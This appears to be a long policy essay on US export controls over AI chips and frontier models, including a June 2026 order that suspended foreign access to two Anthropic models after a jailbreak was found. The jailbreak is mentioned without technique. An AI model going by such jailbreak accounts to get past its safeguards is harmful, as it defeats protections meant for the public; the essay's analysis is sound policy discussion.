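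Suppose the phone company's Chinese shareholder is on the Entity List. Its 45 percent stake would be too small to extend the list's restrictions to the phone company, but large enough to give the supplier a reason to ask more questions. If the government then sold 5 percent to another listed Chinese company, the listed owners would hold exactly half, and the phone company would face the same restrictions as they do. Anthropic's rule would still not exclude it based on ownership share alone, because that rule requires more than 50 percent.

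The Affiliates Rule also settles how to treat longer chains of ownership, which Anthropic's announcement left unclear. BIS based the rule on the Treasury's sanctions test, which works through the chain one company at a time. If the Chinese owner in the earlier example were listed, the restrictions would therefore extend through the Singapore holding company to the Malaysian firm.

In autumn 2025, the United States agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year as part of a trade truce in which China suspended new controls on rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. A developer that took the rule as the US government's considered judgement of these customers would have had to change its mind within six weeks because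 of a trade deal, even though the subsidiaries presumably posed much the same risk before the truce as after it.

### What the buyer will do with it

BIS also restricts certain uses, including work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and some military intelligence. These restrictions generally apply to everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items that could otherwise be exported almost anywhere. A closed model that isn't on the control list may still need a licence if the developer knows the buyer wants it to design a missile.

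Much depends on what the exporter knows. BIS tells exporters to look for "red flags", circumstances that suggest the buyer's story is untrue. Its examples include an order that does not fit the buyer's business and 120-volt equipment going to a country that uses 220 volts. An exporter who sees a red flag must investigate. If there is none, the exporter can usually rely on what the buyer says.

BIS also warns companies not to "self-blind": they must not tell their sales staff to keep customers from mentioning what they plan to do with a product. This modest duty would be useful in developers' own use restrictions. It would count against a cloud company that avoided asking a foreign intelligence unit why it needed to store millions of phone calls.

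BIS can also settle the question of knowledge by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which says that certain sales need a licence and binds the company without any public rule. In April 2025, for example, the government informed Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. The public found out because Nvidia had to tell its shareholders that it expected to lose up to $5.5 billion. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models also applied to one company. These letters let officials act within days of discovering a danger. But voters may never hear of them, and a developer that receives one has only the executive branch's view to defer to.

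### Licences and exceptions

If the sale needs a licence, the supplier checks whether an exception applies. Some exceptions depend on the item, some on the country, and one covers certain exports to government agencies. Strategic Trade Authorization, the exception that BIS extended to the UAE, lets exporters send many sensitive items to trusted destinations without a separate licence for each sale. Exceptions rarely apply to restrictions on the recipient or the use, and none allows dealing with someone whom BIS has banned from receiving American exports.

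Otherwise the supplier must apply for a licence or abandon the sale. BIS publishes the standard it will use to review applications. Under a "presumption of denial", it will almost certainly refuse the licence, while under "case-by-case review" officials weigh each application. The review standard can matter more than the licence requirement itself. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review. China stayed in D:5, but some of its companies gained a realistic chance of buying chips that they could not have bought in December.

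### The AI Diffusion Rule

Before 2025, the controls on AI chips were aimed mainly at China and at places from which chips might reach it. In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send the most advanced chips anywhere in the world. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies mostly had until 15 May to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Exceptions to the licence requirement divided countries into three tiers.

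The top tier consisted of the United States and eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Their companies could buy chips almost without limit. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the D:5 states, which could expect refusal. All other countries were in the middle tier and faced quotas. Through 2027, the standard allocation for a middle-tier country was 790 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power. That is about 50,000 H100s. A company could get more by meeting strict security standards and becoming an approved operator of data centres.

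The middle tier grouped Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, India and Israel with Saudi Arabia and the UAE. A supporter could say that the purpose was to keep chips from reaching China, and that even an honest democracy could let them through if its customs checks were lax. That is a fair reason for a quota, but the Polish government might still have wondered why it was trusted with fewer chips than Germany, which belongs to the same alliance and customs union.

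The rule also introduced the first American export control written specifically for model weights, under ECCN 4E091. It applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations (additions and multiplications), roughly five times the outside estimates for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. An H100 chip running at 40 percent of its theoretical speed performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a cluster of 100,000 would reach the threshold in about a month.

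A developer needed a licence to send such weights abroad, although companies based in the top tier had a broad exception. Published weights were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the best published one. The second exemption made sense because restricting a model achieves little when a better one is freely available. It also meant that the control would have covered fewer models each time a Chinese company published a stronger one.

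In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's duties were due to begin, the Trump administration said that it would not enforce the rule and planned to repeal it. The text remained in the regulations, unenforced, for another eighteen months, although some accounts treat the announcement as the repeal or date the repeal to early 2025. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes how the delay left companies unsure whether the parts of the rule that restated older guidance still held.

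BIS formally removed most of the rule on 19 November 2026, including the entry for weights, a control on frontier models that the United States had never used. It kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls over foreign-made chips.

### The November 2026 rule

The rule that repealed the AI Diffusion Rule also dealt with rented chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS took the position in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over a network is not subject to the EAR. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia. The June 2026 order raised the related question of whether using a hosted model counts as an export.

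BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) controls the chips rather than the rental. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country, including allied ones, if it knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company based in Macau or a D:5 state. The same applies if the company is based elsewhere but its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, put the number of D:5 states at more than twenty, but described the rule as covering data centres in those states, which leaves out centres elsewhere that serve their companies.

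The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. The control list calculates the figure for a chip as follows:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second × bits in each number

The formula multiplies by 2 because a multiply-and-add counts as two operations. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion multiply-and-adds a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or about 15,832. With 16-bit numbers, the speed halves but the bit length doubles, so the TPP is the same. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives about 758 chips, or 95 servers with eight chips each.

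That is a small part of a modern data centre. Stargate UAE's planned cluster was to have an estimated 100,000 chips, each more powerful than an H100, so giving Chinese companies less than 1 percent of its capacity would cross the threshold. However, 758 H100s are far too few to build a frontier model from scratch. Running at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, they would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. But they could adapt an existing model or serve one to a great many users, and BIS says it is concerned with running advanced models as well as training them.

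Morrison Foerster points out several features that make the control harder to avoid. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a large order among neighbouring buildings. A data centre that bought its chips legally for other customers needs a licence if it later switches them to a Chinese company above the threshold. Centres that were already serving such companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence. A company that only answers users' questions may still be able to avoid the rule by renting 700 chips at each of twenty unconnected sites, because it does not need the closely linked chips that training a large model requires.

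Volvo Cars appears to count as a Chinese customer under the headquarters test, as it does under Anthropic's ownership rule. The phone company does not, because its majority owner is the government of its own country, which is not in D:5. The supplier would still have to look into the Chinese stake, since BIS expects checks on direct and indirect ownership and control. The phone company's order for 64 chips would be about a twelfth of the threshold anyway.

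BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products people see, reasoning that they do not pose the same threat to national security. This fits a rule about weapons, hacking and espionage, but a government concerned mainly with how autocracies influence public opinion might have restricted recommender systems first.

### Five countries with a risk of diversion

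The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS considers the risk of diversion, in which a buyer passes chips on to someone who could not have bought them directly, higher than normal in these countries. US officials were already examining Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with Chinese links. Johnson cites reports that Megaspeed made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia's chips and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

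The licence requirement does not apply to companies based in the United States or to their subsidiaries, provided that the shipments are reported. These reports are due every month, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company in São Paulo can therefore import chips without a licence, while Brazil's health ministry needs one. This difference makes diversion easier to police, but it also encourages the ministry to rent servers from the American company, which can later cut off its access, instead of owning them.

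Combined with the country groups, the November rule produces an order that few people would arrive at by asking who is elected.

| State | Do voters choose the government? | Country group | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes | A:5 | No licence on account of the country |
| Brazil | Yes | In no D group | Licence, except for US-based companies |
| Iraq | Yes, though armed factions distort its politics | D:5 | Licence |
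| UAE | No | A:5 since July 2026 | Licence, except for approved entities |
| Saudi Arabia | No | D:4 | Licence |
| China | No | D:5 | Licence |

Brazil has competitive elections and independent courts, but its ministries have no list of approved buyers to join, while the UAE, G42's parent state, does. The UAE probably negotiated for this status with investments and security promises, and Brazil could presumably do the same. The rule may still be a reasonable way to stop smuggling, but a developer cannot treat a licence requirement as a sign that Washington distrusts a government's use of AI, or the absence of one as a sign that Washington approves.

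Foreign governments have a further reason to cooperate. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a move to a more restrictive country group. The Commerce Secretary can also add countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. China objected at once, and its commerce ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

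### Who makes the rules

BIS (2026) announced that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's group of security advisers. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The rule took effect before the public could comment, which the 2018 statute allows. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, and BIS may revise the rule afterwards.

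Congress wrote the 2018 statute, so the rule has a democratic basis. But the statute is so broad that, within two years, officials used it to issue and abandon the AI Diffusion Rule, issue and suspend the Affiliates Rule, and issue the November rule. A developer that defers to its home government because voters chose it is therefore, in practice, deferring to whichever officials currently have the President's support.

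The Remote Access Security Act would address rented chips more directly, by amending the 2018 statute so that BIS could control a foreign person's use of American technology over a network as it controls a shipment. The House of Representatives passed one version in September 2024, which expired without a vote in the Senate, and another in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, which then went to the Senate. BIS relied on the existing statute for the November rule, which helps to explain why the rule controls the delivery of chips to a data centre instead of the customer's access to them. A new statute would also give developers a better reason to defer than a broad reading of the old one, though the bill would leave nearly all the choices about particular countries to the executive.

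### The American AI Exports Program

BIS restricts some sales, while another part of the Commerce Department promotes AI exports. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program, and the department launched it that October. Groups of companies can propose packages that combine chips, data centres, models, security measures and applications, and must name the countries or regions they want to supply. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, loan guarantees, political risk insurance and diplomatic help. The companies must still comply with export controls.

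The order's stated aims are to extend American leadership in AI and to make other countries less dependent on technology from America's adversaries. It does not require a buyer to hold elections, though its call for American standards and "governance models" to spread along with the products might suggest a preference for free societies. Hospital systems for Kenya and Saudi Arabia could both qualify, which seems right for that use.

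The programme is more troubling for security uses. A developer that refuses an autocracy's interior ministry may turn down a sale that its home government wants to finance. Under the order, the government encourages companies to take part but does not require them to. Still, companies that depend on BIS for permission to sell elsewhere may find it awkward to decline.

### European and Chinese controls

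A developer based in France would mainly face the European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation. The EU keeps a common control list, but member states issue the licences. The 2025 list has no entry for model weights. National authorities can still require a licence for an unlisted item that may be meant for weapons of mass destruction, or for certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo. A separate provision covers surveillance tools. The regulation treats making software available electronically to people outside the EU as an export, so letting a non-EU government ministry download a closed model could count. Software in the public domain is largely exempt, as it is in the United States.

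China has a 2020 export control law and a separate catalogue of technologies that companies may not export freely. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added several AI technologies to the catalogue, including software that recommends content to individual users. ByteDance then needed China's permission to sell the algorithm that made TikTok valuable. China regards this technology as worth keeping at home, whereas the US government made nearly the opposite judgement when it exempted recommender systems from its limits on rented chips.

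The Chinese catalogue is broad enough that officials could probably use it to restrict some AI models too. For now, the phone company can download a Chinese open-weight model without asking either government, and would then need a licence only for the chips.

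## The June 2026 order that cut off every foreign user

In June 2026 the US government used export law for the first time to control who could use an AI model. It barred all foreigners from two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

### The April dispute over Mythos

The trouble began two months earlier with Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software flaws without human help. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release, but gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own systems. In late April it wanted to add about 70 more, and the White House objected, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

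Officials worried about misuse. Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, and a few outsiders had gained access to it without permission on the day Anthropic announced the programme. Officials also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the model for the government, whose users included the National Security Agency. An Anthropic spokesperson denied this, saying "Compute is not a constraint" in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

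The worry about misuse deserved real weight, because the government knows more than Anthropic does about who attacks American networks. The complaint about computing power deserved much less, because there the government was acting as a customer that wanted its supplier to serve fewer people, and winning an election doesn't entitle a customer to priority over others.

The objection had no legal force, and Anthropic announced wider access on 2 June. At about the same time, after weeks of negotiation, it offered Mythos to the European Union. Also on 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The review was voluntary, and the order expressly avoided creating a licensing system. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that a classified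 threshold determines which models the order covers. A foreign government therefore cannot know which models Washington will see first.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June.

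Axios' *Scoop* reported that the order required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it, with penalties for non-compliance. The requirement applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. It was not formally a ban, but it took effect at once, before Anthropic had any licences. The law firm HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply.

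Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, said that the company would comply but disagreed with the order. Anthropic argued that if one narrow flaw were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts". Foreign customers lost the best versions of Claude but could still use Anthropic's other models.

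Anthropic obeyed the government's letter because it believed it had to, but it did not defer to the government's judgment and still thought the order was a mistake.

### Two accounts of the flaw

The government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got past the safeguards on Fable 5. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was.

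David Sacks, until recently the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused because it cared more about its product than about safety. A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (quoted in Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). Another official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

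Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could find. It later tested this claim and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) that several weaker models had found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku model, could do the same. The company added that government researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

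Anthropic had an interest in this result, and its statement of 12 June had not mentioned the exploit code. But it named the models it had tested, whereas by its account the government had at first offered only verbal evidence. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also told the government in an open letter that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". The public evidence supports Anthropic's account of how serious the flaw was. It does not show that officials were foolish to worry on the Friday, when a company that knew Anthropic well had just told them that the safeguards had failed.

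A ban on foreigners was nevertheless an odd response. A jailbreak works equally well for criminals inside and outside the United States, so if Fable was too dangerous for a British hospital, it was also too dangerous for the American public. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it withdrew the model from Americans too, which hid this problem. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other developers' models with similar abilities. A Cato Institute commentary objected that such limits, if necessary, should apply to many more models.

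Some people suspected that the order came from a grudge against Anthropic. Pete Hegseth welcomed the letter as proof that he had been right to break with the company in February. His reaction made the order harder to accept as a neutral judgement about risk, though it does not show why the Commerce Department acted.

### Whether export law reaches a hosted model

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, like the one Nvidia received about its H20 chip in 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identified two legal grounds in it. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a provision of the Export Administration Regulations that lets officials demand a licence when they see too great a risk that an item will reach certain countries' military intelligence services.

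Both grounds concern which items need a licence, so they don't settle whether Anthropic exports anything when a computer in Virginia answers a question typed in Toronto. The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) approached this problem in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* by asking what the government was trying to control.

The controlled item could have been the model's weights. This is the easiest case, since sending a copy abroad is plainly an export, and the deemed-export rule can cover showing the weights to foreign staff in California. But ordinary customers never receive the weights, so a control limited to the weights would not have affected Fable's foreign users. It would have locked out some of Anthropic's own researchers, including people who might have been needed to fix the flaw.

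A sovereign deployment is more exposed to American export law. If a state insists on running the model inside its borders, someone has to send a copy of the weights there, and the strongest part of that law applies to the transfer. The state may gain some protection once the copy has arrived, particularly if it controls the machines, but it will need the US government's permission again for the next version.

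The government could instead have been trying to control dangerous answers. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which include some cyberattack tools. If Fable explained to a foreign user how to build such a tool, the explanation might well count as an export. But most answers contain no controlled technology. A Canadian paralegal who asks for a summary of a lease receives none, even if the model could supply some to another user.

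To bar the paralegal, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were so weak that only a complete ban could keep the dangerous answers from foreigners. That argument depended on the disputed facts about the jailbreak, and it mostly failed if Anthropic was right about its safeguards.

The third possible argument was that any use of the model from abroad is an export. This would justify the whole order, but it was the most doubtful of the three. American export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use software over a network. The House of Representatives would have had little reason to pass the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 if the law already covered such use. The November 2026 rule on rented chips did not rely on this argument either, and regulated deliveries of chips instead.

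The government's defenders could reply that Congress wrote the 2018 statute broadly because it could not foresee every new technology, and that a model able to attack computer networks is just what it had in mind. This is a decent argument for controlling such a model in some way, but it is weaker as a reading of the word "export". Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, quoted by the Cato Institute, argued that lawmakers designed these rules for "discrete transfers of static information between known parties". A chatbot, by contrast, gives different answers to millions of people whom its developer may not be able to identify.

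### How the controls ended

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of vetted American organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new safety filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. The closest thing to published settlement terms is a list of commitments in Anthropic's 30 June post. The company promised designated government agencies earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and its reports on hackers before publication. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry-wide standard. Anthropic described some of this as a continuation of earlier work and did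 not call any of it a condition for lifting the controls.

HSF Kramer noticed a smaller change that may matter more to foreign customers. Anthropic's updated privacy policy says that the company may collect information about users' citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic learns to sort its users this way, it could obey the next such order without cutting off Americans. That would be better for Americans but worse for everyone else, because far fewer American voters would complain about an order that affected only foreigners. The June order also hurt American businesses, and officials had to worry about the damage to the country's AI industry.

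Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. The company said losing Fable 5 had caused it "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion had built its product on the model and claimed a contractual right to use it. It argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the 2018 export statute and a law on economic emergencies, and violated the general law on how agencies must act. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that Legion also sought a preliminary injunction.

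Legion dropped the suit once Anthropic restored access, so no court has decided whether using a hosted model from abroad is an export. One of Legion's lawyers said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The government could use the same method again, and if it lifted the next order within three weeks, that order might also escape court review.

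HSF Kramer concluded that a company in Anthropic's position may do better by cooperating than by suing. That may be good advice for a company that needs its product restored quickly. But courts are one of the main reasons to trust an elected government's decisions, and they can only review decisions that someone challenges.

### How allies fared

Lutnick's letter applied to friends and enemies alike. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but a few days after it British researchers could not use the model. The European Union lost access to Mythos within days of Anthropic's offer, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

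In practice the order hit friendly and neutral countries hardest. Anthropic already refused to supply China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, so almost all the foreigners who lost access lived in countries it had been willing to serve. Officials could answer that hackers in a hostile state can open an account through Britain or Singapore, and that there was no time to design a more precise order. The hacking risk is a reason to distrust foreign accounts in general, but it doesn't explain why the order covered Britain's own safety researchers. Lutnick could have added one sentence exempting the governments of the trusted countries in group A:5.

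After the order, Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, warned against relying on a single supplier, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting. A White House spokesman replied that the administration was trying to balance innovation with security concerns that affected both the United States and its allies.

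The European Commission had already proposed measures to reduce the EU's dependence on foreign technology earlier in June, before the letter, but the order gave supporters of that policy a strong example. The leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies that includes the United States, met in the French Alps a few days later. Amodei and other AI executives attended, but RUSI reports that the discussion with Trump did not cover the directive. There was talk of a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models, which would help the allies on the list, though Chatham House expects it to increase other countries' fear of falling behind.

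The order also undercut the American government's effort to sell AI abroad. The American AI Exports Program promised faster licence reviews to the companies it selected, as Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) noted. But the allies meant to buy from those companies had now seen that American AI could stop working on a Friday evening. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, thought other countries' growing interest in sovereign AI might frustrate the export plan.

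Allies have few good substitutes. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, point out that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier models. They discuss a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3 scored higher than any earlier open-weight model, but it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best closed models achieved on about 20 tasks. It completed a simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven.

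The testers had turned off some of the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison exaggerates the difference an ordinary customer would notice. But a government that wants to find security flaws in its power grid before an attacker does would still have preferred the American models. Woodward and Rogoyski do not think most countries can afford to build frontier models. They recommend negotiated guarantees of access, local machines for running models, open-weight models in reserve, and ordinary good security, since most intruders still get in through well-known weaknesses.

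### Government influence over later releases

Before the June controls ended, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. It released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials, although Sam Altman said the company had planned to open them to everyone. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank usually critical of Trump. The think tank argued that OpenAI must have noticed what had happened to Anthropic. This inference is reasonable, because a request is hard to refuse when the government has just shown what it may do to a company that says no.

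Later that month CNBC reported that the White House was taking over decisions about who could use new frontier models before their general release. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, wrote that Anthropic's Glasswing list and OpenAI's similar Daybreak list would need official approval. Quartz (2026) described the new programme, Gold Eagle, as a central government body with the power to choose the partners. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this.

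At a White House meeting in early August, the leading developers agreed to a framework for government review. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration decided not to publish it, so outsiders do not know which models it covers or who counts as a trusted partner. A foreign government that wants early access may therefore have to persuade American officials, under rules it cannot read, before the developer's own judgement of it matters.

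Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a public list of the exact abilities that worry the government could help an attacker. It is much harder to see why the standards for choosing partners must be secret. A developer would reveal nothing dangerous by telling a foreign ministry that it must protect its accounts and report any flaws it finds.

By October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had also become a vice chair of a White House task force on AI, responsible for relations with the companies. Asked that month whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep developers in line, he said they were, Stan reported. He cited earlier limits on exporting encryption and added that the executive branch had other tools, including Justice Department prosecutions. He also said that Anthropic had come under controls within two hours of refusing to pull back its model.

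Michael may only have meant that the government will act quickly when a company ignores a real danger. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had told Fortune (2026) in July that the government lacked the tools it needed. Congress had passed no law that let officials order a developer to withdraw an unsafe model, so they used a law written for foreign trade. But this harms foreign customers over an American dispute. If the Commerce Department threatens a developer's exports to win a dispute about safety in the United States, a hospital in Manchester can lose its model even though neither the hospital nor Britain's elected government has done anything wrong.

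### Obeying one elected government at the expense of others

Suppose the elected foreign government from the earlier example uses Mythos 5 to look for flaws in its hospitals' computers. Its parliament has approved the project and its courts can review it. Then the US government orders the developer to cut off the foreign government's access. A developer that believes in deferring to elected governments can't defer to both, because the foreign government wants the service to continue and the US government forbids it.

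The developer cannot use the argument from elections to decide which government to follow. Voters can remove both governments, and both know things about their own security that the developer does not. If anything, the foreign government has the better democratic case in this example, because its legislature debated the project, while the American order came from one department in an unpublished letter. The developer's ties to American society give it some reason to favour Washington. In June, though, the deciding factor was that the United States could punish Anthropic and the other governments could not.

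Anthropic was probably right to obey the order. It had at least a plausible legal basis, and officials may sometimes have to act on a threat before they can explain it. Everyone, including foreigners, would be worse off if companies obeyed only the security orders they agreed with. A foreign government usually has no right to be supplied, but it does have a fair complaint if it has come to depend on a service and loses it overnight, much as a sudden eviction can wrong a tenant who has no right to live in the flat forever.

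The US government accepts that complaint when it is the customer. On 5 June the president signed a national security memorandum that tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that Americans depend on for their missions. A week later the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off America's allies in much the same way, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* observed. The Israeli officials who drafted the Nimbus contract had wanted the same protection. An American developer cannot honestly promise it to any foreign state, because the US government can also order the service cut off.

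A developer can still warn foreign customers before they sign that an American order may interrupt the service, keep an older model ready as a replacement, and apply for licences for hospitals and safety researchers on the first day of the order. It can also challenge an order that seems unlawful, even if negotiation would bring its product back sooner. In June, Anthropic was better placed to ask an American judge whether the order was legal than the governments of Britain, Canada and France, which had no vote in Washington and no contract with the Commerce Department.

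## What an export licence does and does not decide

The June order was a prohibition, but the US government far more often permits a foreign sale, either by granting a licence or by not requiring one. The developer may then feel that elected officials have already judged the buyer, so it doesn't have to. This deference is convenient because it works for every customer. A developer that sells to Abu Dhabi doesn't have to claim that it owes the Emirati government anything, because it is deferring to the US government's judgment of the buyer.

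### The case for leaving the judgement to officials

Suppose the unelected government from the earlier example wants chips and a model for its interior ministry. American officials may know that this government is about to free some political prisoners, that it lets American aircraft use its airfields, or that the ministry's deputy head sells secrets to China. They can consider all of this when deciding whether to allow the sale, and voters can remove a president who does it badly. The developer sees only its own contract, so if it refuses on principle, it may ruin a deal that would have freed the prisoners.

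Companies running their own foreign policies have also set some terrible examples. In 1970 ITT, an American telecommunications company with large investments in Chile, offered the CIA money to help keep Salvador Allende from becoming president. Better-intentioned companies would still contradict one another. One might refuse to sell to Israel, another to India, and a third might choose which country to refuse based on its staff's latest protests. If officials decide, every seller faces the same policy, and foreign buyers have someone to negotiate with.

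People who hold this view need only think that officials make fewer mistakes than sellers would and that voters can correct them. Similarly, a pharmacist who fills a prescription relies on the doctor's diagnosis, and patients would be worse off if every pharmacist insisted on making her own.

The argument for deferring to the government works only if officials have examined the sale, and with frontier models they often haven't. Most foreign use of a hosted model needs no licence, so a ministry in Riyadh can open an account without anyone in Washington making a decision about it. A company that treats the absence of a ban as official approval is mistaken. Even when officials do examine a sale, they may not consider what would make it wrong.

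### Seven states compared

Two measures of democracy help show what officials look for. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives each country up to four points on each of 25 indicators. Political rights, such as fair elections, account for 40 of the 100 possible points, and civil liberties, such as free speech, account for 60. The score describes the freedoms people have in practice, so armed groups as well as governments can lower it.

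*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) sorts states into four categories using data from V-Dem, a research project that asks more than 4,200 scholars and other experts about particular countries. A closed autocracy has no multiparty elections for its executive. An electoral autocracy holds such elections, but they are not sufficiently free and fair. An electoral democracy has free and fair elections. A liberal democracy also protects civil liberties and has courts and a legislature that restrain the executive.

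The table combines these categories with the scores in Freedom House's *Countries and Territories*. The chip column shows only whether the country itself triggers a licence requirement, since the rules on particular buyers and uses apply everywhere.

| State | Freedom House score | V-Dem category for 2025 | US defence treaty | Diffusion Rule tier, 2025 | Licence for advanced chips, December 2026 | Supported by Anthropic and OpenAI |
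|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 92, Free | Electoral democracy | NATO | Top | No | Both |
| Israel | 73, Free | Electoral democracy | None | Middle | Probably not | Both |
| India | 62, Partly Free | Electoral autocracy | None | Middle | No | Both |
| Brazil | 73, Free | Electoral democracy | Rio Treaty of 1947 | Middle | Yes, except for US-based companies | Both |
| UAE | 18, Not Free | Closed autocracy | None | Middle | Yes, except for approved entities | Both |
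| Saudi Arabia | 9, Not Free | Closed autocracy | None, though the two states signed a lesser defence agreement in 2025 | Middle | Yes | Both |
| China | 9, Not Free | Closed autocracy | None | Bottom | Yes | Neither |

Israel's chip entry is the least certain. BIS lists Israel in group D:4, which concerns missiles, and the November 2026 rule restored earlier licence requirements for D:4 states, according to Morrison Foerster. But those requirements exempted countries that also belonged to a group of partners called A:6, which includes Israel.

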